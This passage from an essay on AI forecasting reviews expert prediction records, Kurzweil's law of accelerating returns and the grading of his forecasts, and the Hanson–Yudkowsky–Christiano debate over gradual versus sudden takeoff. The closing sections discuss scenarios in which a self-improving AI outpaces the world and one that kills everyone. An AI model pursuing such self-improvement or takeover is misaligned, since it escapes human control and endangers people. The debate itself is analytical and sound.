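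The paper also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. *AI timeline predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a simpler check that assumed everyone lives to 80, and found 31 predictions inside the forecaster's lifetime and 34 outside it. If the law were true, a forecaster of 30 would put AI about forty years further off than a forecaster of 70, but AI Impacts found a correlation of almost exactly zero between age and predicted waiting time.

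Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached their prediction, where "expert authority" could mean an expert relying on intuition or a journalist relying on an expert. Good, Hans Moravec (Vinge's source) and several others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, confirmed the mix-up and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

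Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field. The table also gives AI Impacts' median dates for the predictions made since 2000. "AGI" researchers work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
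| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups are small, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000, but their forecasts differ. AGI researchers expected AI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more, or people who think AGI is close may be more likely to work on it. Correcting the error therefore doesn't show that the experts were good forecasters.

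Armstrong and Sotala had independent reasons to doubt these predictions. People become good at judgments they make repeatedly and get quick feedback on, and nobody gets feedback on when human-level AI will arrive. They also objected to forecasts like Vinge's that rely on hardware trends. Steady engineering effort is fairly predictable, unlike new ideas, and few such forecasters had shown that AI needed only engineering effort.

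A story about the mathematician David Hilbert in MIRI's essay illustrates how hard it is to predict when ideas will arrive. In the early 1920s, the story goes, he told an audience that they would probably all live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some of them would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof of a certain result about powers of √2. The result about powers of √2 was proved within a few years and Fermat's last theorem in 1994, but the Riemann hypothesis was still open when the essay appeared in 2013.

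### Experts who expected too little

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) cites three mistaken predictions about technology. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from splitting atoms "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but the brothers flew in 1903. A *New York Times* editorial published 69 days before their flight had estimated that it would take one million to ten million years, according to EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019).

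Some of these remarks are more damaging than others. Wright was discouraged after a summer of failed glider tests, according to Natural History (2006), and may have been complaining more than forecasting. The newspaper's figure was closer to mockery than to a forecast. Fermi gave a probability, and a single miss at 90% doesn't show that he was badly calibrated. Rutherford knew as much as anyone about splitting atoms, but in 1933 physicists had to do it by the laborious method of bombarding them with particles. Yudkowsky suspects that Rutherford was judging the future by the tools he had.

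Yudkowsky argues that experts who say a technology is "fifty years" away are mostly expressing the feeling of not seeing how to build it, and that this feeling is much the same fifty years before the event as it is two years before. Such forecasts can still be right, since people also said that powered flight was decades away when it really was. He thinks outsiders are even worse placed to judge, because progress depends on what the leading team knows. He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

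That is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI is decades away, but not a reason to expect it soon, because a feeling that stays the same as the event approaches is not evidence of when it will happen.

### What a list of failures can prove

Collecting only the misses can make any forecaster look foolish, whether they said a technology was near or remote. Ten cases in which an expert called an invention remote and it appeared within five years would be a terrible record if experts had made twenty such statements, but an excellent one if they had made two thousand. Simon, Minsky and Good show that able people can expect a technology far too early, and Rutherford and Fermi show that they can expect it far too late. To learn how often each error happens, one has to count the forecasts that came true as well. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, suggested doing this for other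 technologies, such as space flight and quantum computers, if enough old forecasts survive.

In 1973 Donald Michie published a survey of computer scientists that covered roughly ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, the largest group chose "more than 50 years". They were right, although MIRI notes in its essay that this answer covers both several decades and several thousand years. The six public predictions from the same early period in AI Impacts' data all gave waiting times shorter than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. These limited data indicate that the famous early failures came from unusually optimistic people, so it is unfair to use them to discredit the whole field. Public statements still tended to be more optimistic in later decades, when survey respondents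 gave dates roughly ten years later than similar people did in public.

In the other count of predictions, most participants were too pessimistic. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would beat the human world champion. One person gave the correct year, 1997. Thirteen said 1992 to 1995, twenty-eight gave later years, and one said never. Eleven expected it to take until 2010 or later, even though chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades. Forecasters who extended that trend, including Ray Kurzweil, were almost exactly right. They had a single measure that showed regular progress, but in 2013 MIRI knew of no such measure for AI as a whole.

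## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who built the first scanner able to read print in any typeface and used it in a reading machine for blind people. His forecast for computer chess was almost exactly right, and he thought he could also date human-level AI using the amount of computation that $1,000 buys. In the books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and in a 2001 essay, he argued that this amount follows a predictable curve. He called the principle behind the curve the law of accelerating returns, and forecast human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045.

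The 1999 book also contains well over a hundred smaller predictions about life in 2009 and 2019, so people can grade Kurzweil in a way they can't grade Good or Vinge. He puts his accuracy for 2009 at 86%. Other graders have scored his predictions between 7% and 42%.

### How the law works

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) starts from the idea that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's chips. Any single method follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off as the method nears its limits. The pressure to find something better then produces a new method with its own S-curve, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Kurzweil thought that these successive curves add up to exponential growth that continues after each method levels off. He counted five such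 methods in computing, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, and he expected it to end by 2019 without ending the exponential growth.

To test this, he plotted the calculations per second per $1,000 of 49 machines on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. His line bent upwards, as computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil called this "double" exponential growth, because the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

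He explained the bend with a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give ordinary exponential growth, dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant. He then added N, spending on computing, which was also growing exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = cNW, so the growth rate of knowledge, cN, rises with spending. The formula he printed for this step simplifies to slower growth, but solving the equations does give a double exponential. Unlike a hyperbola, a double exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date.

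The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data puts calculations per second per $1,000 at 10 to the power of 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11. It gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | About 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 11 thousand trillion | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

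The model assumes that improvements to chips never get harder to find. If they do, progress could slow despite rising spending, as with economic growth.

Kurzweil also applied the law far beyond computers. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to have calculated this by applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + ... + 10 × 1,024 = 20,460. Continuous growth would give about 15,000 years.

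The larger problem is that nobody has defined a year of progress. The Long Now Foundation (2005), summarising one of Kurzweil's talks, wrote that the next century would bring as much change as the last 20,000 years. By Kurzweil's own reckoning, that is far less than 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate, because the whole twentieth century contained only 25 years of progress at that rate.

In 2001 Kurzweil's law covered "all of technology", but in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) he restricted it to information technologies, among which he now included genetics and medicine. When critics asked why razors had stopped short of eight blades, he replied that razors were not yet an information technology. The narrower law is more believable but also harder to refute, because a defender can say that any technology that fails to accelerate hasn't become an information technology yet.

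### From cheap computation to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power so that he could use his curve to predict a date for AI. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power around 2023. If the brain does ten times as many calculations per second, the date is only about three years later.

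Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". For the software, he relied mainly on copying the brain. He expected scanners to improve as fast as computers, and billions of robots the size of blood cells to map a living brain from the inside by about 2030. Researchers would then extract the brain's methods and run them on faster machines. He thought this was manageable because the genome, without its repetition, holds only about 100 million bytes of design information for the brain, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time.

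Kurzweil spent only a few sentences on another route, in which computers would learn to read during the 2010s and people could then have them read all of the world's literature. This is much closer to what happened. Today's language models were not built from brain scans and get most of their abilities from training on enormous amounts of text.

The curve gives 2023 for the hardware, and Kurzweil reached 2029 by adding six years, his judgment of how long the software would take.

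Kurzweil's 2045 date also depends on a threshold he chose. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, about the capacity of all human brains combined. If people spent $1 trillion a year on computing, they would add a billion times that capacity every year, which he judged would amount to a rupture in history. He had acknowledged in 2001 that growth would remain finite and have no mathematical break.

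Hardware has fallen behind Kurzweil's schedule. He expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010. According to his own review, the fastest machine late that year had about an eighth of the necessary speed, and IBM planned to start up a fast enough one in 2012. The gap is wider for cheap computing. In 2023 Nvidia's best graphics card for home computers cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 80 trillion standard calculations per second. That is 50 trillion per $1,000, some 400 times less than his estimate for the brain. His forecast allowed for circuits specialised for neural networks, and the card is faster at the less precise arithmetic such networks can use, but not by enough to close the gap.

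### What he kept and what he changed

Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He told Science Friday that human-level AI would probably come before 2029 but that he saw no reason to change the prediction, and that he was sticking with 2045.

His description of the evidence did change. In the same interview he called 81 years of computing progress "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". A straight line means a constant doubling time, but in 2001 he had stressed that the line was not straight. Part of the difference is that the newer series starts with the relay computers of around 1940, leaving out the slow early decades. But in 2001 he also thought the doubling time had halved since the 1960s. Without that acceleration, the law is a long-lived version of Moore's law, and the forecasts for the 2040s would take either more time or more money to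 come true.

Kurzweil has held to these dates since. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports an October 2025 talk in which he described the singularity as people merging with AI by 2045 and expanding their intelligence a millionfold. On a podcast quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said of AGI, "I still predict 2029". Elon Musk had predicted 2026, and Kurzweil thought that year's systems would resemble AGI without convincing everyone. The podcast's host, Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated both of Kurzweil's dates in 2026.

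### Who chooses the milestones

Unlike computing power, the acceleration of history as a whole has no unit of measurement. In 2005 Kurzweil tried to show it by plotting fifteen lists of milestones, such as the first cells, the first tools, printing and the computer. He found that the gaps between milestones shrink steadily towards the present.

Kurzweil used some of the physicist Theodore Modis's lists of milestones. In 2002 Modis collected thirteen sets of turning points since the Big Bang and fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to them. He preferred the S-curve, on which the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline. Modis later argued that Kurzweil had mistaken the steep middle of an S-curve for an endless exponential, and that the choice of milestones was too subjective to support the conclusion.

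Shrinking gaps between turning points can come from the way people remember history. Suppose a historian names ten turning points from the last hundred years, ten from the thousand years before that and ten from the previous ten thousand. The list will show sharp acceleration towards the present. A historian with the same habit in 1900 would have found acceleration towards 1900. Kurzweil replied that fifteen lists by different people showed the same pattern, so one person's selection couldn't explain it. This answers the charge that he picked convenient events, but all the compilers lived in modern times and knew recent events best.

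Modis also inferred more from the lists than they could support. For example, he concluded from his S-curve that the universe is about halfway through its life.

Kurzweil agreed that each technology levels off, but replied that another then takes over. This had happened four times in computing by 2001, which is a good reason not to equate the end of Moore's law with the end of progress. It is weaker evidence that a particular successor will arrive on time. Kurzweil expected the sixth method, three-dimensional circuits of carbon nanotubes, to be prevalent by 2019, but chips are still made of silicon. He also accepts that the succession of technologies must eventually end. In 2001 he thought physical limits would become an issue within a couple of centuries, and in 2010 he expected computing to reach them late in the 21st century.

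### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the software half of the argument in 2011. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for *Technology Review*, they pointed out that the law of accelerating returns describes past rates of progress and, unlike a physical law, could stop holding. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because programmers would also need to understand scientifically how human thought works. They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more deeply scientists study a natural system such as the brain, the more special cases they find, and the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. Allen and Greaves thought people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

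Kurzweil published a reply in the same magazine that month. He argued that computing as a whole can be predictable even though single projects are not, just as the behaviour of a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict one molecule's path. He repeated his argument from the genome and added that the brain reuses the same patterns of wiring, so researchers don't have to work out each of its trillions of connections separately. He also thought that scientists are prone to pessimism because they struggle daily with the next step in their work and find it hard to imagine progress many steps ahead.

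The comparison with a gas is weak because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from that of its molecules, while Kurzweil was extrapolating from a single history. The argument from the genome is better, but a short set of instructions can produce something that takes a very long time to understand. By 1998 biologists had the complete genome of a tiny worm and a map of its 302 neurons, but decades later they still couldn't fully explain its behaviour.

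AI developers avoided the complexity brake by training large neural networks on text and other data. The networks acquired abilities that their developers had not programmed and only partly understood. Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that a theory of human thought had to come first, and their expectation for the end of the century now looks overcautious. Kurzweil correctly predicted that a way forward would open much sooner than they believed, though he was wrong about the main route.

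### More computing without proportionate value

The Australian economist John Quiggin questioned whether more computing power brings a proportionate increase in economic value. One reason it might not is that people use a scarce computer for the most valuable calculations first. If each doubling of a machine's power were worth an extra $100 a year to its owner, exponential growth in power would produce only linear growth in value. Ten doublings would multiply the power by 1,024 but add only $1,000 a year.

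Barkley Rosser made a similar point about innovation generally in a 2005 reader comment on the economics site Econlib. He wrote that the number of patents had been accelerating for decades, while productivity growth had changed only slightly. One would expect this pattern if each further round of research yields less.

Kurzweil replies to economists, correctly, that official statistics miss much of the improvement in quality. A phone that replaces a camera, a map and an encyclopedia can lower measured sales while making its owner better off. But his curve rises by a factor of more than a hundred trillion over the twentieth century, and no plausible correction to the statistics would be nearly that large.

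Quiggin's objection does less damage to the forecast for 2029. Most extra computing power only makes existing uses a little better, but a doubling that lets a machine take over an entire job could be worth far more than the one before it. The slow gains from word processors and spreadsheets show that growth in computing power can't be used to measure progress in everything else, but they don't show that the gains from human-level AI would be slow.

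### A smooth curve and a feedback loop

People who expect superintelligence have also disputed the law. Yudkowsky described three schools of thought about the singularity, placing Kurzweil in the "accelerating change" school and himself, with Good, in the "intelligence explosion" school. He argued that Good's feedback loop does not imply a smooth law of history.

The loop would be just as strong if technology had advanced at a slow, constant pace for centuries beforehand. A smooth curve also does not imply an explosion, because AI engineers might only keep the old trend going as chips get harder to improve.

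The two theories also lead to different predictions. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, computing power per dollar doubles about every ten months in 2029, the year he expects machines to match people, and about every eight months in 2045. The curve shows no additional speedup when machines become able to do an engineer's job.

Suppose a team of human engineers takes ten months to double the speed of a chip, and an equally capable AI running on that chip then takes over. The new chip makes the AI think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes five months and the one after that two and a half. If nothing else slowed the AI, all further doublings would fit into ten months. Slow experiments or harder problems could prevent this, but Good's argument is a reason to expect the old trend to break around the time machines become capable engineers. Kurzweil relies on the trend continuing for another sixteen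 years from that point.

Kurzweil predicts a steady climb from human-level AI in 2029 to a singularity in 2045, which would refute Good's prediction. A takeoff lasting a few months would instead confirm Good's prediction and refute Kurzweil's.

Kurzweil can reply that his data already include this feedback, since engineers have used computers to design computers for decades. But those engineers still thought at human speed, so the data can't show what happens once designers think faster. He gives two different answers in his essay. In one passage, he imagines scientists who think a million times faster than people and make a century of progress in an hour, but his graph of the same period shows computing power doubling about every eight months.

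### Kurzweil's grades and other people's

Early in 2010, the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil objected that he had made 108 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), Kurzweil judged 89 of them entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", which meant that they would come true within a few years. Together these made up 94% of the predictions. Of the other six, he called three partially correct, two about ten years off and one wrong.

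In October Kurzweil published a full review that divided the same book into 147 predictions. He graded 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The famous 86% comes from counting the first two groups, 127 of the 147, as correct. Diamandis was still using the figure in 2026, in the title of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*. Kurzweil considered the 12 essentially correct predictions late, and counting only the 115 he graded as correct gives 78%.

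Stuart Armstrong, who had studied the 95 dated predictions of AI with Sotala, wanted graders other than Kurzweil. He first picked ten predictions for 2009 at random and judged five of them at least partly true. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he then divided the book's chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and couldn't decide on the rest. A separate group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

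Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), using 105 statements and 34 assessors, 24 of whom rated every statement. Of their 3,078 ratings, about 24% were on the true side and 65% on the false side, and half of all ratings were plain "false". The assessors were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated "false". Kurzweil did particularly badly on virtual reality.

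These are percentages of ratings, not of predictions. Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of several futurists in 2022, averaged the 34 assessors' scores for each 2019 statement. Only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true", while 32 rounded to "false". Averaging exaggerates the failure somewhat, since a few dissenters can pull a prediction out of the top category. But Luu was right that the 24% does not mean that about a quarter of the predictions came true.

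Luu also graded Kurzweil's predictions directly, using a Wikipedia list that Diamandis had once cited to support the 86% figure. The list covers predictions from several books for dates up to 2019. Luu counted a prediction as right only if all of it was true as written, and found 4 right out of the 59 that were definite enough to grade.

| Grader | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
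|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | 59 for dates up to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

None of these figures has a baseline, because nobody asked other well-informed people in 1999 to predict the same things. Armstrong argued that even 30% is much better than chance, since a detailed prediction can fail in many ways and succeed in only a few. He suspected that most people would have done much worse at predicting 2019. He may well be right, but some of Kurzweil's successful predictions were easy. The four successes Luu counted include continued economic growth without a global collapse, and the wider use of cochlear implants, which was already under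 way.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took a milder view in 2022. He concluded from Armstrong's two gradings that Kurzweil's record was somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive overall but with some notable hits. He also drew on a review of old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who had done better. He argued more broadly that if casual guesses could turn out tolerably well, today's more careful long-range forecasts deserve to be taken seriously.

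Luu thought that Karnofsky had judged the forecasters too generously at each stage, for example by leaving near misses out of the count for the science fiction writers. Luu also doubted that modern forecasters gain much by attaching probabilities to their conclusions if the inputs are still guesses. Luu is more convincing than Karnofsky on Kurzweil. Unfavourable ratings of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 outnumber favourable ones by nearly three to one, and anyone who had planned a business around those predictions would have lost a lot of money. Of Karnofsky's ratings, "mediocre" is fair for the 2009 predictions, but "fine" is too generous for the later ones.

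### How wording decides the grade

One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 begins "Cables are disappearing" and describes mice, microphones, displays, printers and keyboards that communicate by short-range wireless. Kurzweil graded it correct, noting that he hadn't said the cables would already be gone. Armstrong looked at the cables around his own desk and called it weakly true. Luu called it wrong. They largely agreed about the facts, but Kurzweil judged whether change was heading in the predicted direction, and Luu judged whether the prediction accurately described an office.

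Another prediction was that "the majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition". Kurzweil conceded that this had not happened, but graded the prediction partially correct because good dictation software for phones had appeared in December 2009 and was becoming popular. Armstrong marked it false. Partial credit is hard to justify here, because "majority" means more than half and Kurzweil was crediting himself for a trend he hadn't predicted.

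There is a subtler problem with the prediction that "Computer displays built into eyeglasses are also used". Kurzweil graded it correct because soldiers and a few consumers were using such displays. He hadn't said that they would be common. But Luu points out that military pilots already had displays mounted in their helmets in 1999, so a reading loose enough to make the prediction true in 2009 also makes it nearly true when he wrote it. IEEE Spectrum identifies the same problem in a 2005 talk, in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would take over some of their work, many people in his audience already carried one.

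The score also depends on how graders divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, who had taken part in the grading, marked the first half false and the second half true. The volunteers' score therefore includes a success for predicting that most local roads would stay conventional. Another commenter noted that many of the predictions tend to be right or wrong together, so the 147 predictions provide much less evidence than 147 independent ones would.

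### The date that is still open

Many of Kurzweil's predictions failed because he misjudged what people would want. Dictation software became good enough for ordinary use, but most people kept typing. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 doesn't depend on habits in the same way, because it would come true if even one company built such a system. The predictions that failed because the technology was late, such as self-driving cars on most highways by 2019, are more relevant to that forecast.

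Among those predictions, Kurzweil seems to have done best on software. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that he overestimated changes in hardware and biology, while his predictions about speech recognition and machine translation came true, though several of them only just before 2020. He had expected translating telephones to be in common use by 2009. If human-level AI were equally late, it would arrive around 2039. That is a rough guide at best, since it assumes that a thirty-year forecast would be off by the same ten years as a ten-year forecast.

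His record for 2009 and 2019 also doesn't reflect how bold his 2029 forecast was. When he made it in 1999, leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought that human-level AI would take much longer, and they have since changed their minds, as TIME notes. Few forecasts made thirty years ahead look more reasonable as the date approaches. But the forecast coming true would not by itself prove the law right, because Kurzweil's curve tracks how much computing power $1,000 buys, and leading AI companies reached their present position by spending billions.

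Kurzweil has agreed to a test of one of his forecasts. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges could not tell it from a person in conversation, under detailed rules the two men negotiated. In 2010 he wrote that if a computer passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money but Kurzweil's vision would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor had implied that it was wrong by centuries. That is a fair point about which man understood the future better, but the forecast would still be wrong for anyone who had relied on the date.

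## Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden and gradual takeoff

Kurzweil expected a smooth climb from human-level AI to the singularity, while Good's argument pointed to a sudden one. Since 2008, people who all expect AI to transform the world have argued over whether the takeoff will be gradual or sudden. Yudkowsky has consistently defended a sudden takeoff. His first main opponent was Robin Hanson, the economist who had used the spacing of earlier growth eras to project a new, faster one. His second was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback.

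### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. MIRI later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, along with a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities.

Yudkowsky argued that Good's feedback loop could run inside a single project. People have improved their tools and institutions for thousands of years but have never been able to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could redesign itself. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander recalls that Yudkowsky expected the process to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting. The first project to achieve this could end up more powerful than the rest of the world.

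Hanson thought progress came from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, whose makers trade with and copy one another. Better gears helped people build steam engines, and steam engines made railways possible, but nobody could name the day industrialisation happened. If one project does 2% of the world's AI research and keeps its results secret while its rivals share theirs, the rivals have 98% of the new ideas. Each of the secretive project's ideas would have to be worth about fifty times as much for it to keep up.

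Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counted as evidence. Hanson relied on the few earlier transitions on record, such as the spread of farming and industry, although none involved machines that could think. He distrusted new theories that nobody had checked against familiar cases. Yudkowsky thought those transitions were a poor guide to a process in which the designers themselves improve, and preferred to reason about how that feedback, which nobody had observed, would work. He did accept one historical case, the evolution of the human brain, which gave a single species control of the planet in a short time by evolutionary standards.

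A blogger at Econlib agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. Most economists would have considered both positions in the debate extreme.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw the next decade very well. Hanson expected the first human-like AIs to be copies of individual human brains running on computers, but machine learning advanced much faster than brain copying. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that events since 2015 had gone further in his direction than he had expected, and he counted this as his own error. Systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had become versatile with simpler methods than he had thought necessary. But they did not redesign themselves, and rival companies soon built similar ones, which is closer to what Hanson had described.

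### A slow takeoff is still fast

Christiano revived the case for gradual change in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", without relying on copied brains. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the start of the first one-year period in which it doubles. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
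|---|---|
| About 25 years, as now | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

"Slow" here describes a world economy growing more than six times as fast as today's, with a further fivefold acceleration to come. Christiano was arguing against people who thought that growth would jump from the top row of the table to the bottom one or beyond, but he told Alexander that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

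Christiano argued that slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, because weaker systems have large effects before the strongest ones exist. Yudkowsky called this misleading because, although weaker systems would matter sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, most people who in 2021 expected a slow takeoff also expected the large effects at a later date than he did.

AI Impacts checked whether world output had ever sped up more abruptly than the definition allows. It looked for doublings that were not preceded by another doubling over a period up to four times as long, and found two apparent cases, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC. Output estimates for that period are so rough that that case is only weak evidence that the economy can speed up so abruptly.

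*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a more serious objection, that AI could improve gradually and still affect world output suddenly. If AI produces 0.1% of world output and grows fivefold every year while everything else grows by 3%, total output grows by 3% in the first year, 5% in the second, 12% in the third, 44% in the fourth and 145% in the fifth. By Christiano's definition this is a fast takeoff, because output more than doubles in the fifth year after rising by only 75% over the previous four, even though AI's growth rate never changes.

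### Whether a slightly worse AI is slightly less powerful

Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to make, and that the slightly worse AI will have almost as large an effect on the world. He added that if a company can raise enough money to build an AI that could take over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier, built an AI that would merely transform the world, and profited from it.

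In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in an online chat, after Yudkowsky had gone through it passage by passage. Yudkowsky accepted the first premise in some sense for almost any technology, but denied the second. He said that an hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it almost worked but produced hardly any power, and that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He returned most often to the chimpanzee, which he said has at least 95% of the human brain's design and far less than 10% of our effect on the environment.

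Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution was selecting chimpanzees to survive and reproduce, so an easy change that would have made them much better at science could go unused for millions of years. AI developers are looking for usefulness and will make such changes as soon as they find them. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it finally opens one, but few companies make that mistake.

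Yudkowsky replied that the example showed what kinds of mind are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. A fairly small change to a chimpanzee's brain produced a brain that could learn to build nuclear plants, although none of our ancestors ever needed to. AI engineers might come across a similar change. Alexander calculated how long this would take if AI research kept evolution's proportions. The seven million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees are 1.4% of the time since complex animals appeared, and 1.4% of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. He called the comparison forced, and it is, but it shows that even evolution's jump took time. On this scale, a chimpanzee-level AI would have about a year to double the economy before human-level AI arrived, and it couldn't do that.

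The chimpanzee example shows that a small change in design can have enormous effects, but not how often that happens when skilled engineers are searching for such changes and can sell what they find. Christiano is right that these conditions should make large unused opportunities rarer.

They had a similar disagreement about self-improvement. Christiano wrote that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny difference in design can determine whether the reaction dies out or grows. If each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 rounds, whereas an average of 1.001 makes it grow about 22,000 times.

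Alexander objected that AI has no equivalent of lost neutrons, since even a system that finds improvements slowly keeps them. Yudkowsky's comparison could still hold if each improvement makes the next much harder to find, as in the case where Good's machines never get past a certain level. Then a mediocre self-improver would stall while a slightly better one kept improving. But only an AI working alone would stall this way, and Christiano was thinking of AI and human researchers working together. He expected AI tools to double the pace of the whole field at some point, after which the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He also expected AI to be about as fast as human researchers when it overtook them, so he estimated that it would take around a year to become twice as useful. Yudkowsky could imagine this taking an hour or a month.

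Yudkowsky doubted that useful AI would affect world output much, even if it arrived early. He said that designing a vaccine already took a day and that permission to sell it took years, and he expected governments to delay AI products in the same way. In the future he considered most likely, the economy grows at its normal rate, without output ever doubling in four years, until an AI that needs nobody's permission kills everyone. This makes his view difficult to test, because he predicts normal growth until then.

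### Crowded fields and neglected ones

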